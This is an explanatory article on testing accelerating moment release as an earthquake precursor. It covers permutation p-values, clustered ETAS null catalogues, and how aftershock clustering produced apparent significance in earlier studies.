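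The extra 1 in the formula stands for the real catalogue. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains why it is included. If there is no precursor and the simulation is accurate, the real catalogue is one more draw from the same process. With 999 simulations, its result is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has an 81 in 1,000 chance of ranking 81st or better.

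Many researchers leave out the 1 and divide 80 by 999. With that many simulations the difference is trivial for a single test, but with 20 simulations the shortcut gives a false positive 9.5% of the time at a nominal 5%. The shortcut can also give a p-value of exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random reshuffles per gene. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero even if none had an effect, and no correction for multiple testing could remove them, because zero times any number is zero.

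### Three kinds of null catalogue

The simplest null catalogue scatters earthquakes randomly and uniformly in space and time. A second keeps the real locations and shuffles the times. A third comes from the ETAS model, which includes aftershocks. Hardebeck and colleagues used all three for California and Nevada, with two versions of the ETAS catalogues.

| Null catalogue | What it keeps | What it loses |
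|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | Number of earthquakes and their magnitudes | Concentration along faults, and all clustering |
| Real places, shuffled times | Number, magnitudes and places | Clustering in time |
| ETAS | Approximate number, range of magnitudes, broad map of activity, typical aftershock behaviour | Sharp outlines of the faults, and the actual order of events |

Shuffling the dates in a catalogue preserves clusters in space but breaks them up in time. Suppose a mainshock triggered 200 aftershocks near its fault within a few months. After shuffling, the 200 locations are unchanged, but their dates are spread over half a century. These events now add to the running total at a steady pace instead of in a short burst.

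Seismologists have mostly relied on nulls without clustering in time. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, list four in common use: a uniform rate everywhere, a rate that varies from place to place but not over time, observed locations with random times, and observed locations with the observed times shuffled. In the last three, earthquakes are more frequent in some places than others, but none of the four makes one earthquake more likely because another has just occurred.

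Some researchers instead try to remove the clustering from the real catalogue, usually by deleting every smaller earthquake within a set time and distance of a larger one. Luen and Stark think it implausible that the remaining earthquakes behave like independent events. Deleting neighbours forces a minimum gap between those left, so they are more evenly spaced than random events would be.

### The ETAS model

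The statistician Yosihiko Ogata introduced ETAS in 1988. The version below ignores location and follows the notation of Helmstetter and Sornette, in *Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity*. The expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ k·10^(α(mᵢ − m₀)) · g(t − tᵢ),

where the sum runs over all earthquakes before t.

The background rate μ covers earthquakes that no earlier one triggered, such as those that result directly from the movement of tectonic plates. Each past earthquake, with magnitude mᵢ and time tᵢ, adds a term of its own. The factor k·10^(α(mᵢ − m₀)) is the average number of aftershocks it triggers directly, where m₀ is the smallest magnitude in the model, k is the average number for an earthquake of that smallest size, and α sets how quickly the number grows with magnitude. The function g spreads those aftershocks over time according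 to Omori's law:

g(t) = θc^θ / (t + c)^(1+θ).

Here c is a short delay that keeps the rate finite at the moment of the earthquake, and θ sets how fast the rate decays. Hardebeck and colleagues used c = 0.095 days and θ = 0.34 for California. With these values, 56% of an earthquake's direct aftershocks come within a day, and about 6% come more than a year later.

The branching ratio n is the number of direct aftershocks per earthquake, averaged over all magnitudes. When magnitudes follow the Gutenberg-Richter law with slope b, and α is smaller than b,

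n = kb/(b − α).

Individual earthquakes can differ enormously from this average. Helmstetter and Sornette give an example with b = 1, α = 0.8, m₀ = 0 and n = 1, which gives k = 0.2. A magnitude 7 earthquake then has about 80,000 direct aftershocks, a magnitude 5 has 2,000, and a magnitude 0 has one about a fifth of the time.

The branching ratio n has to stay below 1, because otherwise each generation of aftershocks contains, on average, at least as many earthquakes as the one before. Zhuang and Sornette show that the long-run rate is μ/(1 − n), where μ is the background rate, and that this is finite only when n is less than 1. If n is 0.6, the total rate is 2.5 times the background rate, and 60% of all earthquakes are aftershocks.

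### Simulating a clustered catalogue

An analyst can build an ETAS catalogue one generation at a time:

1. Draw the number of background earthquakes from a Poisson distribution with mean μT, where T is the length of the catalogue, and scatter them at random over the period.
2. Give each one a place, drawn from a map of background activity, and a magnitude, drawn from the Gutenberg-Richter law.
3. For each earthquake, draw its number of direct aftershocks from a Poisson distribution whose mean is k·10^(α(m − m₀)).
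4. Give each aftershock a delay drawn from g, a place near the earthquake that triggered it, and a magnitude drawn from the same Gutenberg-Richter law.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the new aftershocks, until a generation has none within the period.
6. Combine all the generations and sort them by date.

*Embracing Data Incompleteness for Better Earthquake Forecasting* notes that the process should end in a finite time as long as n is below 1. The process is also fast, which matters when a test needs hundreds of catalogues. An older method moves forward in time and recalculates the rate from every previous earthquake. According to *SB-ETAS* (2024), its running time grows with the square of the number of earthquakes.

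The resulting catalogue contains no precursor because the model draws each magnitude independently of everything that happened before. Chance alone therefore determines whether an earthquake is a magnitude 4 or a magnitude 7.

The simulation must generate the large earthquakes itself. An analyst can instead insert one by hand, as *Bayesian modelling of the temporal evolution of seismicity using the ETAS.inlabru R-package* (2022) does with a magnitude 6.7 earthquake on day 500 of a 1,000-day catalogue. This is useful for studying aftershocks but unsuitable for testing precursors, because an inserted mainshock has no connection with the activity before it, whereas a real one might be an aftershock of that activity.

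A synthetic catalogue that starts from background earthquakes alone also lacks the aftershocks of earthquakes before its start date. Its beginning is therefore too quiet, which by itself looks like a slight acceleration. Simulating a longer period and discarding the early part avoids this.

Hardebeck and colleagues chose all these ingredients for California and Nevada. The real catalogue averaged 67.2 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more per year from 1950 to 2005. Earlier work had classed about 60% of earthquakes as recognisable aftershocks, so they set the background rate at 40% of the total, or 26.9 a year, and spread it over a grid according to where earthquakes had occurred. They then adjusted the triggering until the simulated aftershock rates over ten and thirty days matched the California averages for mainshocks of magnitude 4.7 and above. They made the number of direct aftershocks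 grow tenfold with each unit of magnitude, so α equals b. The formula for n above does not apply when α equals b, and n is then finite only if magnitudes have an upper limit.

One version of the synthetic catalogue drew magnitudes from the Gutenberg-Richter law, and the other drew them from the real list of magnitudes. The real catalogue has 42 earthquakes of magnitude 6 or more, while the first version averaged 38 and the second 52. The second had more because errors in the recorded magnitudes tend to inflate them, and larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks. Purely random catalogues with between a quarter and four times the real number of earthquakes were used to check whether the mismatch mattered, and the C values did not depend on the number of earthquakes.

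### Why clustering looks like acceleration

In a search for AMR, a burst of earthquakes adds a lot of strain in a short time, which bends the running total upward if the burst comes near the end of the window. The burst also makes a large earthquake more likely, because each additional earthquake could be a large one.

The second effect can be large. If b is 1, one in a hundred earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more reaches magnitude 6. If a region normally has two such earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a year, its chance of a magnitude 6 in any year is about 2%. If a burst produces 40 in one year, the chance rises to 33%. Large earthquakes therefore tend to strike during bursts, even though none of the smaller earthquakes was a sign of preparation.

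The window in an AMR study ends at the mainshock, so a burst of earthquakes that happened to trigger the mainshock is always at the end of the curve. If no mainshock had followed the burst, no analyst would have ended a window there. Tuning makes the curve look more like acceleration by including quiet years before the burst and excluding earlier clusters. A burst of a few weeks looks like a steep step at the end of a curve covering several years, and a power law with a small exponent can fit that shape well because it rises sharply only at the end.

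A Poisson catalogue has no triggering, so it lacks both effects. Activity fluctuates less, and the date of the mainshock is unrelated to the fluctuations. It will therefore yield fewer strong accelerations than a real catalogue even if AMR does not exist.

Helmstetter and Sornette tested how well triggering alone can predict earthquakes by forecasting events in synthetic ETAS catalogues from the times and magnitudes of earlier ones. Alarms covering 1% of the time predicted about 21% of the earthquakes above magnitude 6. The advantage over random alarms shrank quickly when they tried to predict more, because many large earthquakes were unrelated to earlier activity. So an acceleration caused by triggering can have some forecasting value. But forecasters can already get that value from aftershock statistics, as Hardebeck and colleagues point out, and the acceleration is not evidence that a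 region is approaching a critical state.

### The significance test of 1998

Bowman and colleagues knew that their search might find acceleration even in random data. They cited Ramsey's theorem, which says, loosely, that a large enough random set will contain any pattern one looks for. They generated 1,000 synthetic catalogues to measure this risk.

Each catalogue had 100 earthquakes, placed at random in a square with sides of 2,000 units and at random times between 0 and 1,000. Magnitudes ran from 5.5 to 7.5 and followed the Gutenberg-Richter law with b = 1. Bowman and colleagues put a mainshock at the centre of the square at time 1,000 and searched for the circle with the lowest C. With a mainshock of magnitude 7.5, slightly under half of the catalogues had a C of 0.7 or less. With a mainshock of magnitude 8.5, fewer than 40% did.

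A single case of AMR was therefore very weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledged. But all eight Californian mainshocks had passed the test, so the researchers multiplied the probabilities and got (1/2)⁸ = 1/256, or about 0.004. On that basis they rejected chance as the explanation with more than 99% confidence.

Bowman and colleagues took the threshold of 0.7 from the real results. This is harmless here, though it resembles tuning, because it amounts to judging each set of eight by its worst member, and an analyst can apply the same rule to simulated sets. Hardebeck and colleagues called the use of synthetic catalogues an important step forward, but found three serious faults in how Bowman and colleagues used them.

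Bowman and colleagues placed each synthetic earthquake independently, so the earthquakes did not cluster. They added the mainshock at a fixed time and place, which meant no burst could trigger it. They therefore showed at most that real earthquakes differ from independent ones, which seismologists had known since Omori's work on aftershocks. They took the result as evidence that earthquakes are not purely random, and described it as consistent with the critical-point theory but not proof of it. Ordinary aftershocks would have produced the same kind of departure from randomness.

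The search of the synthetic data was also narrower. It varied only the radius, and used the same period and magnitude range every time. For the real mainshocks, the period varied as well, and sometimes the cutoff. The final probability is very sensitive to this difference, because it is an eighth power. If the freedom to choose a start date had raised the pass rate from 50% to 70%, the chance of eight passes out of eight would have been 5.8%, and at 80% it would have been 17%. Any pass rate above about 69% puts the result on the wrong side of the 5% threshold. (In one respect the synthetic search was looser, since it allowed exponents up to 1 instead of 0.8. But curves in that range are almost straight and can hardly produce a low C.)

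Finally, multiplying the eight probabilities assumes that the eight results are independent, but they all came from one catalogue. The Loma Prieta and Coalinga epicentres are only about 170 km apart, so the published circles around them overlap, and the Loma Prieta window contains all the years used for Coalinga. A cluster in the overlap can help produce a low C for both earthquakes. Hardebeck and colleagues concluded that once one mainshock has a C below 0.7, others are much more likely to have one too. If the eight results were equivalent to only four independent ones, the probability would be 1/16, or about 6%.

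If a simulated catalogue contains many mainshocks, the analyst does not need to estimate how the results for different mainshocks depend on each other. The analyst searches the seismicity before every mainshock in the catalogue and treats all the results together as one outcome. A cluster can then count toward several mainshocks in the simulation, as it can in the real catalogue.

All three flaws lead to underestimating how often chance would produce the result, so the true probability was higher than 0.004. Estimating how much higher requires simulation, and Hardebeck and colleagues found that the answer depended on whether the simulated earthquakes clustered.

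### Clustering and a radio precursor

Andrew Michael of the US Geological Survey, later a co-author of the 2008 AMR study, had already measured how clustering affects a significance test for another proposed precursor, disturbances in very-low-frequency radio signals. From September 1983 to February 1986, Russian researchers used a receiver in Omsk to record signals from Omega navigation transmitters in Liberia and on Réunion. One of them, V. F. Marenko, reported that anomalies in the signals came before earthquakes near the signal path, and calculated a probability below 0.01 of this happening by chance, assuming a Poisson process.

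Michael (1996), in *The Evaluation of VLF Guided Waves as Possible Earthquake Precursors*, re-examined the claim by comparing the earthquake rate inside prediction windows opened by each anomaly with the rate outside them. Nobody had a theory of how soon the earthquakes should follow, so Michael tried delays from 0 to 240 hours and window lengths from 4 to 120 hours, both in steps of 4 hours, for a total of 1,830 combinations. On the Liberia path, the rate in the best windows was 70% higher than at other times. On the Réunion path, it was about seven times as high, but those windows lasted at least 116 hours and anomalies came every 53 hours on average, so little time was left outside them.

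Michael then ran the same search on 1,000 simulated earthquake records from each of three models. The first, a Poisson model, had no clustering. The second drew the gaps between earthquakes at random from those in the real record, so it reproduced the surplus of short gaps. The third also made a short gap more likely to follow another short gap, as happens in an aftershock sequence. The table gives the p-values.

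| Model of the earthquakes | Liberia to Omsk | Réunion to Omsk |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Real gaps in random order | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Real gaps, each linked to the last | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Every row used the same radio data and search. Only the clustering changed, and it roughly tripled the p-values. Clustered earthquakes often bunch up enough to give a very high rate in some set of windows, and independent earthquakes seldom do, so the real result looks more exceptional beside independent ones. Even the third model had less clustering than the real record, so Michael thought the true p-values were higher still.

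Michael also varied the magnitude cutoff, the depth, the distance from the path and the time period. Two of the 22 analyses with the third model gave p-values of 0.05 or less, about as many as one would expect by chance. The best delay and duration also changed between the first and second halves of the record, which a physical cause would not easily explain.

In *Testing prediction methods*, Michael (1997) drew a general rule from the comparison that a successful method must pass against a model that fully reproduces the observed clustering, while a model with too little clustering is enough to reject a method. Adding the missing clustering would make chance successes more common and raise the p-value, so a method that fails against the easier null would also fail against the harder one. A pass against the easier null is inconclusive, because the method could still fail once the missing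 clustering is added. The 1998 AMR result was a pass against a null with too little clustering.

### Predictions that depend on the earthquakes

Michael kept the radio anomalies fixed and randomised the earthquakes. Many tests of earthquake predictions similarly keep the predictions fixed and randomise the earthquakes. Philip Stark, a statistician at Berkeley, argued in 1997 that this tends to mislead, because people usually base predictions on recent earthquakes, so different earthquakes would have led to different predictions.

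Luen and Stark showed how much this matters with a simple rule that offers no new insight into earthquakes. After any earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more worldwide, the rule predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 km. To keep ordinary aftershocks from counting as successes, they excluded any earthquake that followed a larger one within that time and distance.

In a global catalogue for 2000 to 2004, the rule predicted 85 of the 2,013 earthquakes of that size, or about 4%, with alarms that covered less than 0.04% of the area and time studied. Shuffling the dates of the earthquakes 1,000 times, while keeping the alarms where they were, produced at most 48 successes. The rule's success was therefore highly significant by the usual standard, with a p-value below 0.001, although the rule only exploits the fact that earthquakes cluster.

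Shuffling removes the clustering, which is one reason for the result. A clustered null alone would not correct it, because the alarms follow the clusters in the real catalogue, and the clusters in a simulated catalogue would fall at other times and places, where there were no alarms. The analyst would have to reapply the rule to each simulated catalogue so that the alarms followed the simulated earthquakes. Repeating the whole AMR search on each null catalogue does this, because the search draws its windows from that catalogue's own earthquakes.

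Michael's choice is easier to defend than most because the anomalies came from radio receivers, not from an earthquake catalogue. But if earthquakes disturbed the signals, anomalies would tend to follow earthquakes and so precede aftershocks. The anomalies would then succeed for the same reason as Luen and Stark's rule, and the p-values in the table would be too low.

Luen and Stark preferred to keep the observed earthquakes unchanged and compare the predictions with a simple rule. In their weather analogy, forecasting rain for tomorrow whenever it rains today works fairly well, so a meteorologist's forecasts are of little use unless they do better. In Stark's version for earthquakes, the analyst tosses a biased coin after each earthquake above a certain size and announces an alarm only if it lands heads. The analyst can adjust the coin's bias so that the number of alarms matches the number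 in the predictions being tested.

This comparison needs no model of how earthquakes occur. Luen and Stark considered that a major advantage, because large earthquakes are too rare to show which model is right. But the result depends on which rule is chosen, and 21 days and 50 km are no more natural than 30 days and 100 km. A method could also beat a poor rule without being much good.

Researchers also could not compare the 1998 AMR evidence directly with the simple rule, because Bowman and colleagues had issued no alarms and had looked for acceleration only where and when they already knew a large earthquake had happened. To make that comparison, a researcher would have to search for low C values at every place and date, declare an alarm for each one, and count the alarms that no large earthquake followed.

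## What did tests against clustered catalogues find?

Hardebeck and colleagues designed their main experiment to avoid the faults of the 1998 significance test. They searched real and synthetic catalogues in the same way, included aftershocks in some of the synthetic ones, and used many mainshocks in every catalogue. They knew of no earlier AMR study that had treated the two kinds of catalogue identically.

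### Forty-two mainshocks

Eight mainshocks were too few for a statistical test. Hardebeck and colleagues added mainshocks in Nevada, which the 1998 study had left out, and the most recent ones in California. This gave them 15 of magnitude 6.5 or more, which they still considered a very small sample, so they lowered the threshold to magnitude 6 and got 42 mainshocks between 1950 and 2005.

Lowering the mainshock magnitude threshold could have diluted a real signal, because Bowman and colleagues had warned that stress changes from larger earthquakes might hide the acceleration before smaller ones. Hardebeck and colleagues checked whether C depended on the mainshock's magnitude. They excluded two mainshocks with C above 1, and among the other 40, magnitude accounted for only 2% of the variation in C. They could not test mainshocks below magnitude 6, because the search uses earthquakes down to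 two magnitude units below the mainshock and the catalogue is incomplete below magnitude 4.

Hardebeck and colleagues also started every search in 1950 or later. The 1998 study had gone back to 1910 for only the Kern County and Loma Prieta earthquakes, which they called "special pleading". A fair simulation would have to make similar exceptions for some simulated mainshocks, but nobody had written down a rule for making them. Loma Prieta still showed AMR without the early data. Kern County no longer did, with only two years of earthquakes left, but removing it from the sample did not affect the statistical results.

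For each mainshock, the computer tried the grid of radii and start years described earlier and kept the lowest C. Hardebeck and colleagues ran the whole experiment twice, once with a minimum of four earthquakes in a window and once with a minimum of ten. In the real catalogue, the average C rose slightly as they raised the minimum from four to eight, but did not rise further at ten.

### The synthetic catalogues

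They generated ten catalogues with uniformly random places and times, and ten more with the real places and random times. Each catalogue had 42 mainshocks, like the real one, so each set of ten had 420. They also ran two versions of the ETAS model, 20 times each. The version with magnitudes from the Gutenberg-Richter law produced about 760 mainshocks in all, and the version with magnitudes from the real list produced about 1,040.

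The search used only earthquakes of magnitude 4 and above, but the ETAS simulations included them down to magnitude 2.5 because small earthquakes can trigger larger ones. Hardebeck and colleagues modelled each earthquake as a vertical fault plane whose size depended on its magnitude. Three-quarters of the planes ran northwest to southeast, like California's main faults, and the rest ran at right angles to them. The density of aftershocks fell with distance r from the plane as r^(−1.3), starting one metre away, so about 94% of an earthquake's direct aftershocks lay within 10 km of the fault. When the search circle grows by 20 km, it therefore tends to include either all of a small cluster or none of it, much as it does with real earthquakes.

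### Comparing whole distributions

Hardebeck and colleagues did not count how many mainshocks had a C of 0.7 or less, because the answer would depend on the threshold. They compared the full range of C values instead. Let F(c) be the share of mainshocks whose lowest C is c or less. If real earthquakes have more or stronger accelerations than synthetic ones, F for the real catalogue should be higher at small values of c. The one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap in that direction:

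D = the maximum, over all c, of F_real(c) − F_synthetic(c).

When the two sets of values come from the same distribution, the probability of a gap at least this large is approximately

exp(−2D² · nm/(n + m)),

where n and m are the numbers of real and synthetic mainshocks. With 42 real and 420 synthetic ones, the probability falls to 5% when D is about 0.20. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of the real mainshocks had a C of 0.3 or less, against 35% of the synthetic ones. The gap of 25 percentage points would have a probability below 1%, and the test would favour AMR.

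Like the 1998 calculation, the formula wrongly treats the mainshocks as independent. If the 42 real values held only as much information as 20 independent ones, the gap would have to reach about 28 percentage points to be significant at the same level. Treating all 42 as independent lets AMR pass with a smaller gap. Hardebeck and colleagues accepted this bias because it worked against their own conclusion. They might wrongly accept AMR, but were less likely to wrongly reject it.

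Ranking whole catalogues, as in the procedure described earlier, would have avoided the assumption but needed many more simulations. With 20 simulated catalogues, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 5%, and with ten it is 1/11.

### Opposite verdicts from the same earthquakes

| Null catalogue | Catalogues | Mainshocks | Does the real catalogue show more AMR? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 10 | 420 | Yes, at above 95% confidence |
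| Real places, random times | 10 | 420 | Yes, at above 95% confidence |
| ETAS, Gutenberg-Richter magnitudes | 20 | about 760 | Not at 95% confidence |
| ETAS, magnitudes from the real list | 20 | about 1,040 | Not at 95% confidence |

Every row used the same 42 mainshocks and the same search. An analyst using only the unclustered catalogues would have concluded, as Bowman and colleagues did, that the acceleration before large earthquakes was more than chance. When the simulations included triggering, the evidence for AMR disappeared. Raising the minimum number of earthquakes from four to ten made AMR slightly more significant but did not change any of the four conclusions.

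The catalogues with random times kept every real location, so the concentration of earthquakes along faults cannot alone explain the low C values in the real data. The exact level of activity also does not seem to matter, since the quieter and busier ETAS versions gave the same result.

The shapes of the distributions also point to clustering. Many mainshocks in both the real and the ETAS catalogues had C values close to zero, meaning an accelerating curve fitted far better than a line, whereas values below about 0.2 were rare in the unclustered catalogues. Hardebeck and colleagues illustrated the fitting method with a smooth acceleration from an ETAS simulation, which had a C of 0.4.

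Small samples do not explain the very low C values. Most of the best windows held more than the minimum number of earthquakes, and low C values occurred in windows with few earthquakes and with many. Low C values tended to occur with very small exponents m, as expected if bursts of triggered earthquakes just before the mainshock had bent the curves. But Hardebeck and colleagues pointed out that the definition of C might also explain this pattern, since a power law with a very small exponent differs most from a straight line.

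They concluded that AMR implies no physics beyond that of ordinary foreshocks and aftershocks. They also speculated that AMR would forecast real earthquakes no better than existing methods based on clustering. The experiment supports the conclusion more directly than the speculation, because they made no forecasts.

Calling the real and ETAS catalogues "indistinguishable" is a little strong. With 42 real mainshocks, the test needed a gap of about 19 percentage points to detect a difference from the ETAS catalogues, so it could have missed a weak or uncommon precursor. The ETAS model is also imperfect. *Increased earthquake rate prior to mainshocks* (2023) reports that ETAS catalogues do not fully reproduce its results for real catalogues.

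Arnaud Mignan, a proponent of AMR, objected to the magnitude cutoff. Hardebeck and colleagues had used no earthquakes below magnitude 4. According to Guilhem and colleagues, Mignan found that the signals before the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy became significant only when the analysis included earthquakes below magnitude 3.4. The experiment by Hardebeck and colleagues therefore provides little evidence about a precursor confined to very small earthquakes. But L'Aquila is a single case, and choosing a lower cutoff because the signal appears at that cutoff is another form of tuning.

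### Favourable searches in New Zealand and China

Researchers had also looked for AMR outside California, sometimes with encouraging results. Robinson (2000), in *A test of the precursory accelerating moment release model*, reported "qualified support" from three New Zealand earthquakes of magnitude 6.7 to 7.0 between 1993 and 1995. Robinson set the radius of each circular region using a published rule based on the mainshock's magnitude, then let the radius vary by up to 25% either way and the centre move by up to half a degree in each direction. This gave 1,331 candidate regions for each earthquake.

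An earthquake passed if the accelerating curve had less than half the squared misfit of a straight line, which corresponds to a C of about 0.71. All three passed, but this version of the test included the mainshock among the data points, which favours an upward curve. When Robinson left it out, the ratios of squared misfits rose from 0.23, 0.02 and 0.09 to 0.45, 0.10 and 0.49, so all three still passed, two of them narrowly.

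The best circles were centred 50 to 60 km from the epicentres. For the Arthur's Pass and Secretary Island earthquakes, Robinson noticed that shifting the centre and using a smaller radius excluded nearby earthquakes about as large as the mainshock, which would have destroyed the upward curve if included. At Secretary Island, the strain had risen in a straight line until the last earthquake before the mainshock. Robinson called that case the least convincing.

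A second test came closer to forecasting. Robinson used only earthquakes before a chosen date and fitted the accelerating curve around points 10 km apart over most of New Zealand, without fixing the date of the mainshock. A point counted as positive if the curve fitted well and predicted a mainshock within five years. With data up to the start of 1993, a group of positive points appeared near Arthur's Pass. For the best radius, their average predicted date was 1994.43 in decimal years, and the earthquake struck at 1994.47.

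With one more year of data, the predicted date moved to 1995.89, more than a year too late. Positive points also appeared near the 1995 East Cape earthquake, but the search missed the Secretary Island earthquake. Another group of positive points developed off the southeast of the North Island and moved inland. Their predicted dates were in 1996, but no large earthquake had followed there by the start of 1999.

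Robinson counted two successes, one failure and one undecided case. This search gives better evidence than one that looks only where large earthquakes are known to have happened, because it could produce false alarms. But Robinson set the criteria for success after seeing the maps and did not run the same search on synthetic catalogues, so nobody could tell how often two successes in three decided cases would come up by chance.

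A much larger study in China has a similar gap. Guilhem and colleagues cite a search by Jiang and Wu that found acceleration before most of 65 earthquakes between 1970 and 2003. That result is less impressive because Hardebeck and colleagues also found AMR in most of their random catalogues.

### Earthquakes from simulated faults

Robinson later used simulated faults, which can supply far more large earthquakes than a few decades of records. Robinson, Zhou and colleagues (2005), in *Precursory accelerating seismic moment release (AMR) in a synthetic seismicity catalog*, modelled 256 faults in a block of elastic rock, where slip on one fault changes the stress on the others. Unlike an ETAS catalogue, which uses only statistical rules for triggering, this model includes stress, so it could produce a gradual build-up if elastic stress transfer were enough to cause one.

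This experiment used earthquakes on simulated faults instead of real ones, with randomised catalogues as the null. The accelerating curve fitted significantly better than a straight line before only five of the 18 largest earthquakes, which had magnitudes of about 7.1, and the improvement was weak. Of 1,000 randomised catalogues, 8% did at least as well, which is suggestive but misses the usual 5% threshold. Robinson and colleagues concluded that either AMR is unlikely to be a common precursor or the model lacked something that causes it in the real crust.

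The same four researchers then published a larger study, *Tests of the precursory accelerating moment release model* (Zhou, Johnston and colleagues, 2006). They simulated 2,000 years of earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above around Wellington, using seven large faults and 500 smaller ones. The simulated long-term slip rates and general level of activity agreed with geological studies and with 40 years of real records.

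AMR appeared before about 20% of the earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, typically starting about 22 years earlier. It appeared almost as often in Poisson catalogues, and sometimes no large earthquake followed it. The success rate also depended heavily on the rules for choosing the window. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the pattern in catalogues of this kind was essentially an artefact of the sampling method.

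Under Michael's rule, a method that fails against a Poisson null can be rejected. By contrast, the method did do better on the real Californian catalogue than on the unclustered catalogues. The two studies used different search rules, so they are not strictly comparable, but the simulated faults may have produced less clustering than real ones do. The simulation result is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that stress transfer between faults will regularly produce AMR than against a precursor with some other cause.

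In 2001, Vere-Jones et al. simulated sequences that did contain AMR. In their models, earthquake sizes follow the Gutenberg-Richter law up to a certain magnitude, above which earthquakes become rare much faster. As the region approaches its critical state, that magnitude can increase, so the average earthquake grows. Such an episode was hard to recognise in limited data, so a search that finds no AMR before a handful of earthquakes is weak evidence that none was there.

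### A growing correlation length

One test with aftershocks in its null catalogues partly supported the theory behind AMR. The theory predicts that as a region approaches a critical point, strain is released faster and earthquakes become correlated over longer distances. Zöller and Hainzl (2001), in *Detecting premonitory seismicity patterns based on critical point dynamics*, looked for this increase in correlation distance in California at the dates of nine mainshocks between 1952 and 1999. They measured it with a version of the C value, tuned the radius and start date, and mapped the results on a grid. They then tested whether low C values coincided with the locations of earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in the following year.

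For comparison, they made 100 synthetic catalogues. They removed aftershocks from the real catalogue, drew locations at random from the remaining earthquakes, assigned random times and magnitudes, and added new aftershocks according to Omori's law. They compared the maps using Gross and Rundle's 1998 likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much more probable the later earthquakes are under one map than under another.

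If the real map had no special connection with the later earthquakes, about 50 of the 100 synthetic maps should have beaten it on average. The average was 38, for a confidence level of 89%. Without the Kern County earthquake, the average fell to 32 and the confidence level rose to 97%. Zöller and Hainzl excluded it, citing the poor quality of the data before 1952. But it also had the worst score of the nine earthquakes, with 85 synthetic maps beating the real one, so 89% is the safer figure.

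Their null was also easier to beat than an ETAS catalogue. They drew the synthetic mainshocks independently and added the aftershocks later, so a burst of aftershocks could not trigger another large earthquake. They also compared every synthetic map with the real later earthquakes, not with those that followed in the same synthetic catalogue. Real earthquakes tend to strike near recent clusters, which the real map could pick up and a synthetic map could not. Ordinary clustering would give the real map an advantage even without a growing correlation length. The study is mildly encouraging for the critical-point theory, but it did not test AMR or rule out the explanation that Hardebeck and colleagues later found for AMR.

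### A search with fixed windows

Guilhem and colleagues removed all tuning by fixing the radius, period and magnitude range and setting the exponent m at 0.3. They mapped C on a grid across southern California from 1955 to 2005, then compared the maps with the large earthquakes that occurred and with independent models of how stress had built up since 1812. Under the theory, acceleration should appear in highly stressed areas and before large earthquakes. They found no convincing match between changes in activity and areas of high stress, and judged AMR to be of limited use for assessing earthquake hazard in the region.

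## Did later versions of the hypothesis do better?

By the time Hardebeck and colleagues published their results in 2008, many supporters of AMR had stopped using the 1998 procedure. They had replaced its circles with regions based on modelled stress, fixed the exponent and removed aftershocks. Some had also abandoned the critical-point theory. Testing the 1998 procedure therefore could not show whether the newer ones worked.

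### The case for a revised hypothesis

A circle is a crude way to select crust under growing stress, because as the plates move past a locked fault, stress rises in some of the surrounding areas and falls in others. Bowman and King (2001), in *Accelerating seismicity and stress accumulation before large earthquakes*, used what seismologists knew about each Californian earthquake of magnitude 6.5 or more since 1950 to calculate the stress that must have existed beforehand. They reported that the moment rate changed more in regions defined by this stress than in regions of arbitrary shape. This gave the choice of region a mechanical basis, and the theory also implied where acceleration should be absent.

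In 2007 Mignan, King and Bowman derived the accelerating curve itself from the idea of a shrinking stress shadow. A rough version of the argument runs as follows. The stress that a fault exerts on its surroundings falls off approximately as the cube of the distance. Suppose that the stress still missing on the fault is proportional to the time left before the mainshock, t_c − t. The edge of the shadow, where the shortfall drops below some fixed level, then lies at a distance proportional to (t_c − t)^(1/3). The extent of the shadow shrinks as

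(t_c − t)^(D/3),

where D depends on the shape of the stressed areas and the layout of the active faults. This has the same form as the AMR curve, with m = D/3, and it needs no critical point. But the formula rules out very little. An exponent of 0.3 requires a D of 0.9, and any exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some D between 0 and 3. Unless researchers measure D separately, they can't use the exponent to check the theory.

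Supporters could also point to a prediction that seemed to succeed. *Text Classification of the Precursory Accelerating Seismicity Corpus* lists a paper by Papazachos and colleagues, who had fitted accelerating curves to earthquakes in the southern Aegean. In 2002 they predicted an earthquake of magnitude 6.9 ± 0.5 within 120 km of a point near the Greek island of Cythera, around May 2006, give or take two years. A magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck about 70 km from that point on 8 January 2006.

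Tzanis and Vallianatos had studied the same area with similar methods. They estimated a magnitude of 7.1 ± 0.4 and a date of 2003.6 ± 0.6, though they did not call this a prediction. Their date range ended almost two years before the earthquake. Both groups had therefore used accelerating curves to identify the right area, but only one had the right time. A single success with a four-year window is also hard to judge without knowing how often such earthquakes occur there and how the successful group's other predictions turned out. Papazachos and colleagues themselves called for more forward tests.

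### Regions chosen from modelled stress

The method of Bowman and King assumes that the part of the fault that will eventually break stays locked while the rest of it slips. The resulting build-up of stress is the same as if the coming earthquake ran in reverse on its own fault plane, so seismologists call the calculation a back-slip model. They then compute the change in Coulomb stress,

ΔCS = Δτ + μ′Δσ,

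where Δτ is the change in the stress pushing a fault to slip, Δσ is the change in the stress pulling its sides apart, and μ′ is the effective friction, usually set at 0.4. Faults are closer to breaking in areas where ΔCS is positive.

Mignan, Bowman and King (2006), in *An observational test of the origin of accelerating moment release*, tested whether acceleration occurs mainly in the positive areas. They found the best circle around each large earthquake in central and southern California since 1950, then compared the positive and negative areas inside it. Acceleration occurred mostly in the positive areas, as they had predicted.

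Hardebeck and colleagues found that this comparison was biased in favour of the theory. The positive areas filled more of each circle than the negative ones. If the positive area contains 80 of a circle's 100 earthquakes, the search for the lowest C mostly selects a circle in which those 80 accelerate. The other 20 have little influence on the choice, so they will usually fit the curve less well, even if stress has nothing to do with the acceleration. In two of the nine cases, the negative area also had fewer than five earthquakes. Mignan and colleagues gave such areas a C of 1, which guaranteed that the positive area would have the lower C.

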